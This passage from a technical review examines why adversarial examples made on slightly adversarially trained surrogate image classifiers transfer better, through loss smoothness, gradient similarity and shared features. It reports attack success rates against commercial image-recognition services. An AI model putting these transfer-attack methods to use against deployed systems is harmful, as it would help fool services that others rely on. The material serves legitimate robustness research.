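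*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also treats a non-robust ResNet-50 as the usual single surrogate, but separately compares robust and non-robust models of the same architecture. It recommends surrogates that are sensitive to a compact set of pixels, on the grounds that other systems with the same kind of robustness tend to be sensitive to the same regions. This is close to the advice to match the defender's choice.

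Fenaux and colleagues criticised relying on ordinary surrogates because it makes defended models look safer than they are. In their tests on defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. A benchmark with only one ordinary surrogate also cannot show whether a slightly robust one would have done better.

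Researchers have begun to treat slightly robust surrogates as a standard tool. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), a study of radar image classifiers, lists the "little robust surrogate" among the known ways to refine a surrogate. Some developers of new attacks also use a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 0.1 as one of their surrogates. This shows that other groups find the idea credible, but it is weaker evidence than a replication, because researchers can test a new attack without training a series of surrogates and comparing them.

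## How adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother

Adversarial examples from slightly robust surrogates transfer better than those from ordinary ones, but strongly robust surrogates do worse against ordinary target models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother loss. For a given network and label, the loss is a function of the image, and an attack changes the image in steps that follow the slope of this function. Zhang and colleagues argue that even mild adversarial training makes the slope change less between steps, and that perturbations found on a smoother loss work on more networks.

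### How researchers measure smoothness

The slope of the loss $\ell$ at an image $x$ is its gradient $g$. The input Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij}=\partial^2\ell/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$, so $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the gradient changes as image value $j$ changes. After a small change $\delta$ to the image, the gradient is roughly $g+H\delta$.

For certain directions, the eigenvectors of $H$, a move changes the gradient only along that same direction. The change per unit of movement is the eigenvalue, or the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue, $\sigma(H)$, is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change near the image. Zhang and colleagues define the smoothness of a model $F$ as the average of this number over images and their labels:

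$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\sigma\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell_F(x,y)\big)\big].$$

A smaller value means a smoother model. An earlier definition used the fastest change anywhere in the input space, including regions far from any real image. The average better describes the loss near real images, although it can hide a few images where the loss is very rough.

Computing the whole Hessian is seldom practical. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 9.4 million entries, and for a 224-by-224 image about 22.7 billion. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, avoided this by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

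$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

Repeating this with the rescaled result as the new direction $z$ each time leads to the direction of greatest curvature. The distance $h$ matters because many networks use ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so they have no curvature within a piece, but the gradient changes when an attack crosses from one piece to another. A reasonably large $h$ captures these changes, which a tiny one can miss.

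Smoothness here describes how the loss changes with the image while the weights stay fixed. Adversarial training can make the loss less smooth with respect to the weights. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) found that the largest curvature with respect to the weights was still growing at the end of adversarial training.

### Why a rough loss makes perturbations specific to the surrogate

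If the surrogate's loss is rough, its gradient may change direction sharply after each step of a multi-step attack, so the attack follows a series of local slopes. These slopes depend on the details of the surrogate's weights. A target model with different weights has different local slopes, so much of the perturbation may have no effect on it.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has length 1 and the attack moves 0.5 in a direction perpendicular to the gradient, where the curvature is 10. The move adds $0.5\times10=5$ to the gradient in that direction, so the gradient turns by $\arctan 5$, or about 79 degrees. With a curvature of 1, the move adds only 0.5 and the gradient turns by about 27 degrees.

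The target model's loss may also slope in the original direction but lack the surrogate's curvature. In that case, a step of length 1 along the surrogate's new gradient moves the input 0.89 in the shared direction when the surrogate's curvature is 1, but only 0.20 when it is 10. The surrogate's own loss still changes quickly in both cases, so the attacker cannot tell from it that the perturbation has become less useful against other models.

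The perpendicular step is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. When the two directions nearly coincide, curvature mostly changes the gradient's length rather than its direction. If the attack moves 0.5 along the gradient and all the curvature lies in one direction, a curvature of 10 with a cosine of 0.43 turns the gradient by about 45 degrees, while a curvature of 1 with a cosine of 0.90 turns it by about 8. Adversarial training may therefore keep the attack's direction steadier by improving this alignment as well as by reducing the curvature.

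Their attack results are consistent with a steadier gradient. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and attacked it before and after with a budget of 4 grey levels. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After fine-tuning, it classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly. The extra steps then lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points, presumably because the first gradient already pointed in nearly the right direction.

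Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, had already reported that local roughness in the surrogate's loss reduces transfer, and that averaging the gradient over nearby points improves it by smoothing out small bumps. Their comparison of one-step and five-step attacks on ImageNet also suggests that extra steps can fit a perturbation too closely to one kind of network. With VGG-13 as the surrogate, going from one step to five raised untargeted success on the very similar VGG-16 from 58.8% to 90.7%, but lowered it on ResNet-18 from 35.5% to 26.8%. Success also fell on the other ResNet and the two DenseNets. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, however, the extra steps raised success on ResNet-18 from 49.3% to 63.8%.

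Wu and colleagues also argued from the fact that transfer is not symmetric. The five-step examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this gap. VGG-13 does not seem to be a much easier target, since examples made on a ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 41.6% of the time and DenseNet-121 46.9% of the time. DenseNet-121 is probably the better surrogate, and a smoother loss could plausibly be part of the reason, but these comparisons did not measure smoothness.

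### Why adversarial training reduces curvature

The worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises is the loss on the clean image plus the worst-case rise around it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\big].$$

For small perturbations, the rise is approximately $g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The first part is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, where it equals $\varepsilon\|g\|$. The second cannot exceed half of $\varepsilon^2$ times the largest curvature. This gives, up to smaller terms,

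$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon\|g\|+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\sigma(H).$$

The two sides are equal if the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature, because a single perturbation then maximises both parts. The cosine of 0.90 after fine-tuning suggests the bound is fairly tight in adversarially trained networks. Lowering the worst-case rise then means reducing the gradient, the curvature or both.

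Zhang and colleagues simplify the argument by assuming that every training image lies at a local minimum of the loss, where any small change to the image would raise it. The gradient is zero there, so only the curvature term remains. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training with a curvature penalty whose weight grows with the square of the budget.

This is a strong assumption, especially for slightly robust models, because the gradient term always dominates at a small enough budget unless the gradient is exactly zero. As an illustration, with a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10, the gradient term is 20 times the curvature term at a budget of 0.01 and twice the curvature term at 0.1. The curvature term is larger only above 0.2.

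There is some reason to expect small gradients. The CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained ordinarily or with mild adversarial training classified all their training images correctly. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so an image that the network classifies with near-certainty is close to the lowest possible loss. But near-certainty also flattens the curvature, as a network with two classes shows. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the wrong class, and let $w$ be the gradient of the correct class's lead in logits. If $w$ is constant near the image, then

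$$\|g\|=q\|w\|,\qquad \sigma(H)=q(1-q)\|w\|^2.$$

As the network becomes more certain, $q$ approaches zero, and the gradient and curvature terms shrink at almost the same rate. The curvature term divided by the gradient term is $\tfrac12\varepsilon(1-q)\|w\|$, which does not approach zero with $q$. Confidence alone therefore does not justify dropping the gradient term while keeping the curvature term.

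### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) keeps the term that Zhang and colleagues drop. It shows that, for a small enough budget, training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty's weight is $\varepsilon/2$ if clean and perturbed images count equally, and $\varepsilon$ if training uses only perturbed images, as in the form given by Mądry and colleagues.

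They tested this by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some adversarially and others with an explicit gradient penalty. When they matched the strengths of the two methods, the networks had nearly the same gradient lengths, accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Adversarial training with a seven-step inner attack gave similar curves to one-step training. Across these networks, the average gradient length almost determined how vulnerable a network was. The test attack changed each value by up to 0.5% of its range, which corresponds to an L2 norm of at most 0.28. The approximation therefore held for perturbations of roughly the size used to train the slightly robust CIFAR-10 surrogates.

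Shorter gradients are closely connected to a smoother loss, though they do not guarantee one. In the two-class example, halving $\|w\|$ while keeping $q$ fixed halves the gradient and cuts the curvature to a quarter. Later in their paper, Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by approximating the Hessian with products of gradients, which makes the largest curvature no greater than the squared length of the gradient. That bound is unreliable for confident predictions. In the two-class example with $q=0.01$, the curvature is 99 times the squared gradient length. The connection does not depend on the bound, however, since reducing $\|w\|$ lowers both the gradient length and the curvature.

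The attack depends on how large the curvature is relative to the gradient. In the perpendicular example, the gradient turned by an angle whose tangent was the step length times the curvature, divided by the gradient's length. If training shrank the curvature and the gradient by the same factor, the gradient would turn just as far. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) therefore compares normalised curvature, which accounts for the gradient's size. Adversarial training and a gradient penalty each reduced it by more than three orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training. The gradient penalty smoothed the loss at least as well as adversarial training, which left slightly more curvature.

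Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced curvature directly. They fine-tuned ordinary networks without adversarial examples, using a penalty on the change in the gradient between an image and a nearby point. With an attack budget of 8 grey levels, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 36.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 43.7% for an adversarially trained network and 0.0% for an ordinary one. Reducing curvature reproduced most of the robustness, which suggests that lower curvature is more than a side effect of adversarial training.

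These results are consistent if the gradient term matters most at small budgets and the curvature term becomes important at larger ones. The experiments don't fully separate the two effects, because penalizing either quantity tends to reduce the other. For slightly robust surrogates, training probably mainly shortens the gradient, which also smooths the loss. This would also help explain why a budget of 0.1 can have a noticeable effect. A penalty proportional to the square of the budget would be 100 times weaker at 0.1 than at 1, whereas the gradient penalty is only 10 times weaker.

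The effect must also extend beyond the training images, because attackers usually perturb images that the surrogate has never seen. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradients became shorter on training images but longer on test images. The local-minimum assumption is therefore even less plausible for the images used in attacks. The reduction in curvature seems to carry over better to unseen images, at least after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature on 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and found a large reduction on both.

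### Smoothness at different training budgets

Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness in the surrogates from their transfer tests, which were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.01 to 1 and ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNette with budgets from 0.05 to 5. On both datasets, the average largest eigenvalue dropped steeply at small budgets and then levelled off. The three networks trained at each budget had very similar values, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

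The steep part of the curve coincides with the rise in transfer, as one would expect if smoothness caused the rise. It also partly explains why such weak training matters. An ordinary network's loss is so rough that a small amount of adversarial training can remove much of the curvature, even though the resulting network is still far from a useful defence.

At larger training budgets, the loss remains smooth and even becomes slightly smoother, but transfer to ordinary target models declines. Zhang and colleagues found the same decline when they tested their ImageNette surrogates on commercial image-recognition services. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent for an ordinary surrogate and for surrogates with training budgets of 1 and 5.

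| Service | Attack 8/255, ordinary | Attack 8/255, budget 1 | Attack 8/255, budget 5 | Attack 16/255, ordinary | Attack 16/255, budget 1 | Attack 16/255, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The surrogate trained with a budget of 5 did worse than the one trained with a budget of 1 in every comparison. At the smaller attack budget, it also did worse than the ordinary surrogate on all three services, despite its much smoother loss.

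Strong robustness and smoothness go together because, for a given gradient, a network with lower curvature needs a larger perturbation before it makes a mistake. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to cause a mistake, and the gradient has length 1 and lies along the direction of greatest curvature. A perturbation of 0.36 is then enough when the curvature is 10, but it takes 0.73 when the curvature is 1. Smoothness is not all that matters in a surrogate, because the most robust networks would then tend to be the best surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues found the reverse for most attacks on ordinary target models.

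If smoothness alone determined transfer, transfer would rise quickly and then level off, as the curvature does. Smoothness cannot explain the decline in transfer, because a smooth loss only keeps the attack moving in roughly its initial direction. If strong adversarial training turns the surrogate's gradient away from the target model's, the attack will keep moving in a direction that is poorly aligned with the target's gradient.

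## The trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues argue that transfer declines at large training budgets because adversarial training gradually turns the surrogate's gradient away from the target's. At small budgets, the loss becomes much smoother while the gradients stay almost as well aligned as before, so transfer improves. As the budget grows further, the loss gets little smoother but the alignment keeps worsening, so transfer declines.

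### What gradient similarity measures

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between two models' loss gradients at the same image $x$ with the same label $y$:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

Gradient similarity $S$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an attacker takes a short step of length $s$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target model's loss rises by about $s\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|\,S$. The same step along the target's own gradient would raise it by about $s\,\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|$. Similarity is therefore the fraction of this increase that remains when the attacker has to use the surrogate's gradient instead.

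Demontis, Melis and colleagues had already explained transfer in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) by how closely the surrogate's and target's gradients align and how large the target's gradient is. They also found that less complex surrogates worked better, where complexity means how much the loss varies because of its many peaks and valleys. A smoother loss should have fewer, wider peaks and valleys, so the smoothness measure used by Zhang and colleagues continues the same idea. The new question was what happens when a training method improves either smoothness or gradient similarity but worsens the other.

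Zhang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.141 between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG16 target on CIFAR-10. The gradients are therefore about 82 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular, but their similarity is about seven times that typical of two random directions. An attack can build up a large effect from this modest similarity over many steps, provided the similarity persists as the image changes.

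### How the two effects combine

In this account, transfer depends on four properties of the surrogate: its smoothness, its gradient similarity to the target, its accuracy on clean images, and how often the adversarial examples fool the surrogate itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the last two roughly constant by using a strong attack and accurate surrogates. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate labelled 94.3% of test images correctly, and the ordinary one 94.4%. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference in transfer between them.

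They then measured gradient similarity at each training budget, using several target models, and published the results as curves. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, similarity declined gradually as the budget grew and kept declining after the curvature had levelled off.

Adversarial training with the smallest budget, 0.01, lowered the gradient similarity between the ResNet18 and the VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.139, which changes the angle by about a tenth of a degree. This supports the claim that slight adversarial training reduces similarity only a little, but the result applies only to the smallest budget. The evidence for larger budgets is in the curves.

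The explanation fits the rise and fall of transfer, but it does not specify how much smoothness makes up for a given loss of similarity, so it cannot be used to predict the training budget at which transfer will peak. Zhang and colleagues found that the best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget, and suggested that the relative importance of smoothness and similarity varies too.

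The account predicts that the benefit of adversarial training grows with the attack budget. Over a short distance, even a rough loss has little room to change direction, so smoothness should matter less and similarity more. The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, for an ordinary surrogate and an adversarially trained one on each dataset.

| Dataset and target | Attack 4/255, ordinary | Attack 4/255, adversarial | Attack 8/255, ordinary | Attack 8/255, adversarial | Attack 16/255, ordinary | Attack 16/255, adversarial |
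|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 32.7 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| ImageNette, VGG16 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 10.4 | 22.5 | 33.6 | 84.7 |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 60.3 | 94.1 |

The gains mostly follow the prediction. On ImageNette, adversarial training made no difference at 4/255 but added 51 points on VGG16 and 34 on DenseNet121 at 16/255. The comparison at 4/255 is less informative because hardly any targeted example succeeded with either surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate did slightly worse on DenseNet121 at the smallest attack budget and slightly better at the other two, but these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

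Targeted attacks on the commercial services support the same conclusion. With an attack budget of 8/255, the surrogate trained at a budget of 5 did worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At 16/255, its success rate was higher on Amazon (27.6% against 23.8%) and marginally higher on Baidu, but still lower on Alibaba.

### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer that contains both factors. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by using the curvature at real images in place of a limit that holds everywhere in the input space. Let $r$ be the largest L2 norm that the attacker allows. For an untargeted attack, the adapted bound is

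$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{r(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{r-c_G}-\frac{r(1-\alpha)}{r-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of perturbed images that fail to fool the surrogate, and $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the error rates of the surrogate and the target on clean images. $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity at any image. The remaining two terms are distances:

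$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\bar\sigma_F r^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G r^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

Each numerator starts with the loss for the most likely wrong class on the perturbed image and subtracts the clean image's loss for the correct label. This difference is the rise in loss that would cause a mistake. The term $\bar\sigma r^2/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest curvature at any image, bounds how much curvature can change the loss over a distance $r$. Dividing by the gradient's length converts the required rise into a distance. A perturbation that fools the surrogate must move at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient, and one that moves more than $c_G$ along the target's gradient is certain to fool the target.

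If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity $S$, their tips are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A perturbation of length at most $r$ therefore advances at most $r\sqrt{2-2S}$ less along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's. This guarantees a minimum advance along the target's gradient whenever the attack fools the surrogate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then turns this minimum into a probability of fooling the target.

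With the measured similarity of 0.141, the square root is about 1.31. Suppose everything else is ideal for the attacker. Neither model makes mistakes on clean images, every example fools the surrogate, $c_F$ takes its largest possible value, $r$, and $c_G$ is zero. The third term then vanishes, and the bound becomes

$$1-0-0-1.31=-0.31.$$

A probability is never below zero, so the bound gives no information. Under the same ideal conditions, it would become positive only if $\underline{S}$ exceeded 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees between the gradients. Even 0.141 is too high a value for $\underline{S}$, because it is an average and the bound uses the lowest similarity at any image.

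A negative $c_G$ could rescue the bound, but only in a case where the bound is useless. $c_G$ is negative only if, for every image, the target model is more confident of some wrong class after the attack than it was of the correct class before. For any image that the target had labelled with more than 50% confidence, this already means the attack has succeeded.

The adaptation may also set the curvature limit too low. In the proof by Yang and colleagues, the limit has to hold all the way from the clean image to the perturbed one. Curvature along that path may be higher than the largest curvature at clean images, particularly in a network whose training has smoothed the loss mainly around clean images.

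The formula still shows which factors might matter. A smaller $\bar\sigma_F$ raises $c_F$, which raises the bound. Greater gradient similarity also raises the bound. As the attack grows, the allowance for curvature increases with $r^2$ while the penalty for misaligned gradients increases roughly with $r$, which agrees with the prediction about attack budgets. But the bound is far below zero, and a slight increase that leaves it negative need not change the true probability. The case for the trade-off therefore has to rest on the experiments.

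### When smoothness reduces transfer

Yang and colleagues used their theory for the opposite purpose. They wanted to defend an ensemble, a group of networks that make a joint prediction, by preventing examples made on one member from fooling the others. They also proved an upper bound on transfer for small attacks that falls as the models become smoother and their gradients less similar. Their training method therefore penalises both rough losses and similar gradients.

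The two uses are compatible because smoothness preserves the relation between the two models' gradients over a longer distance from the clean image. If the gradients are well aligned there, they stay aligned farther out and the attack transfers. Orthogonal gradients also stay orthogonal, whereas on a rough loss they might align farther out by chance. Smoothness should therefore help an attacker less as gradient similarity declines, so the effects of the two factors are not simply additive.

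The experiments with these ensembles support part of this argument. Under a 50-step attack with a small budget, an ensemble trained only to have dissimilar gradients classified no attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one also trained with a smoothness penalty classified 50.5% correctly. An earlier method that also reduced only gradient similarity failed to stop attacks from transferring between ensemble members. However, a smoothness penalty makes each network harder to attack directly, so reduced transfer does not account for all of the 50.5%. Training with both penalties also smooths every network in the ensemble, whereas an attacker who trains a surrogate does not change the target.

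### Why adversarial training might lower similarity

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline in gradient similarity to the images used in training. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and only changes in certain directions lead from one realistic image to another. An adversarial perturbation may keep an image on this surface or push it off.

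Adversarial training includes off-manifold images and gives them the labels of the original images, so the surrogate learns from a different data distribution than an ordinary target model does. The difference grows with the training budget, because a larger budget allows images farther from the manifold. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that two models trained on the same distribution will, on average, have better aligned gradients than two models trained on sufficiently different distributions. They add that a large budget may also make the network fit ordinary images less well.

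This is plausible, but they did not measure how many of the training perturbations left the manifold, or by how much. The hypothesis also predicts only that lower similarity is likely when the distance between the distributions is "large enough". A method that changed the data without lowering similarity would not refute it, because the change might have been too small.

### The test with data augmentation

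If changing the training data lowers similarity, other ways of changing it should do the same. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of data augmentation, which alters training examples, usually to improve accuracy on new images. Each had five strengths, with three networks at every setting:

- Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels according to the patch's size.
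- Cutout blanks out a region of the image and keeps the label.
- Label smoothing leaves the image alone but moves some of the correct label's probability, from 10% to 50%, to the other classes.

Mixup, cutmix and label smoothing lowered similarity considerably on both datasets, generally more at greater strengths. Cutout lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10 and made little difference on ImageNette. The table gives the similarity between a ResNet18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at the weakest and strongest settings, along with transfer success rates (%) at an attack budget of 8/255.

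| Surrogate training | Gradient similarity | Untargeted, weakest | Untargeted, strongest | Targeted, weakest | Targeted, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4 | – | 32.7 | – |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 71.9 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 13.6 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 44.8 | 46.8 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Cutmix | 0.036 | 37.6 | 15.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 49.1 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 5.0 |

Nearly all the augmented surrogates classified clean test images at least as accurately as the ordinary one, so lower accuracy cannot explain their poor transfer. Augmentation also reduced transfer to commercial services. In untargeted attacks on Alibaba's service with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the success rate fell from 52.2% with the ordinary surrogate to 33.8% with mixup and 29.2% with cutmix.

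The results support the broad claim that training on altered data can lower similarity, but they are weaker evidence that off-manifold images cause the drop in adversarial training. Label smoothing greatly reduced similarity without changing any images. Cutout is the closest of the four methods to adversarial training, because both change the images and keep the labels, and it had the smallest effect. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that changing labels may reduce similarity more than changing images does.

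Label smoothing is also the clearest test of whether low similarity can outweigh greater smoothness, because it made the loss smoother on both datasets and still reduced transfer. Mixup, cutmix and cutout mostly made the loss rougher on CIFAR-10, so either roughness or low similarity could explain their failure. But the size of label smoothing's effect depended on the attack. With projected gradient descent, the weakest label smoothing reduced untargeted success on VGG16 by 26.6 points. With AutoAttack, which combines gradient-based attacks with one that uses no gradients, the reduction was only 4.8 points (from 54.5% to 49.7%), less than the variation between training runs. Part of the reduction may therefore come from projected gradient descent working less well on these surrogates. The reduction from mixup was also smaller with AutoAttack, but still about 14 points.

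### Targets trained on altered data

The hypothesis concerns a mismatch between the surrogate and the target, so changing the target's training should also affect gradient similarity. With an adversarially trained VGG16 as the target, gradient similarity was 0.131 for the ordinary ResNet18 surrogate and 0.178 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training evidently makes a surrogate's gradients less suited to ordinary targets but better suited to targets with similar training.

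Transfer followed the same pattern. Against a VGG16 adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, untargeted success was 22.5% from an ordinary surrogate and 69.6% from a surrogate trained the same way as the target. Targeted success rose from 4.8% to 35.5%. Even this small budget gave the target considerable protection against an ordinary surrogate on CIFAR-10.

When the target was trained with mixup, however, training the surrogate with mixup too raised gradient similarity but lowered transfer. Similarity to a mixup-trained VGG16 was 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.160 for a mixup surrogate. Yet untargeted attacks succeeded 69.3% of the time from the ordinary surrogate and 54.4% from the mixup one, and targeted attacks succeeded 37.5% and 15.8% of the time. This result is consistent with the trade-off, since mixup tends to make the loss rougher on CIFAR-10, but it shows that similarity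 at the clean image can fail to predict which surrogate transfers better.

### Correlations across training methods

To test how closely the two factors correlate with transfer, Zhang and colleagues pooled surrogates from different training methods. They calculated correlations separately for each target model and attack budget, then fitted linear regressions. The table gives their results for a ResNet50 target on CIFAR-10. Positive correlations mean that adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates with greater gradient similarity or smoother losses. The last column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in success rates that the two factors together account for.

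| Attack budget | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with smoothness | $R^2$ for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.912 | 0.540 | 0.909 |
| 8/255 | 0.837 | 0.662 | 0.885 |
| 16/255 | 0.759 | 0.753 | 0.879 |

Similarity matters more than smoothness for small attacks, and the two are about equally important for the largest. At 4/255, similarity alone accounts for 83% of the variation (the squared correlation), and smoothness adds only 8 percentage points. At 16/255, similarity accounts for 58% and smoothness adds 30 points.

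Across the eight target models and three attack budgets, similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in attack success. Adding accuracy and the rate at which examples fooled the surrogate never raised this by more than about five percentage points. Smoothness grew in importance for nearly every target, but similarity declined in importance much less regularly on ImageNette. For DenseNet121 on that dataset, the correlation between similarity and success stayed at about 0.86 for all three budgets.

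These associations are strong for a model with only two factors. They suggest that smoothness and similarity matter for transferability, though a shared cause could still produce the same pattern.

### Whether the correlations explain adversarial training

The regressions compare training methods, whereas the trade-off is a claim about how one method behaves as its budget grows. Differences between methods need not follow that trade-off. On CIFAR-10, mixup and cutmix lower similarity and mostly make the loss rougher, while some other methods in the pool improve both similarity and smoothness. A regression can fit these differences very well even if it fits the series of adversarially trained surrogates badly.

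The published figures make it possible to check how the two factors are related in the pool. If $r_S$ and $r_\sigma$ are the correlations of similarity and smoothness with transfer, and $\rho$ is their correlation with each other, then

$$R^2=\frac{r_S^2+r_\sigma^2-2\,r_S\,r_\sigma\,\rho}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For the ResNet50 target, all three rows of the table give the same solution, $\rho\approx0.30$. For the other seven targets, the same calculation gives values between about 0.1 and 0.4. Smoother surrogates in the pool thus tended to have slightly more similar gradients. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes the loss smoother but lowers similarity. The high $R^2$ therefore comes from a pool of surrogates that shows no trade-off overall.

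A better test would use only the adversarially trained surrogates, or fit the regression to the other methods and then predict transfer at each training budget. If the regression predicted the rise, the decline and the position of the peak, the explanation would have passed a demanding test. Either test would still cover few training budgets on each dataset, and the three networks trained at each budget are so similar that they add little independent evidence.

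Gradient similarity can only partly explain transfer. For a very small attack, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to similarity by definition, so a high correlation between similarity and transfer at 4/255 partly follows from that definition. The decline in similarity at large training budgets shows that the direction of the surrogate's gradient is the problem, but not why that direction changed. Off-manifold training images are one possible cause. A strongly robust network may also rely on different image patterns from an ordinary one, which would lower both gradient similarity and transfer.

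## Whether slightly robust models learn features that other models share

Springer and colleagues attribute the better transfer to image patterns that slightly robust networks share with ordinary ones. This explanation and the one based on smoothness could both be true, but this one leads to separate predictions, some of which can be tested without running any attacks.

### Robust and non-robust features

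Springer and colleagues took their definitions from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the data rather than random defects in a classifier. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. In practice, a network's features are the activations of its penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

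$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter condition. The same feature can be robust at a perturbation limit of 0.1 and non-robust at 3, so a slightly robust network can use many features that a strongly robust one cannot.

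*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* illustrates a weakness in the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose a network adds a robust, useful feature to one that is unrelated to the label but changes greatly under small perturbations. The sum is still useful on average, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the useless part. The sum therefore counts as non-robust, even though all its information about the label comes from the robust feature.

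### The argument for shared features

Springer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-robust feature. The first responds to artefacts, which are statistical regularities in a dataset that predict the label but are unrelated to the visible object. The second responds to a small part of a larger pattern that robust features use, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is part of the shape of the whole dog. They describe this second kind as entangled with the robust features.

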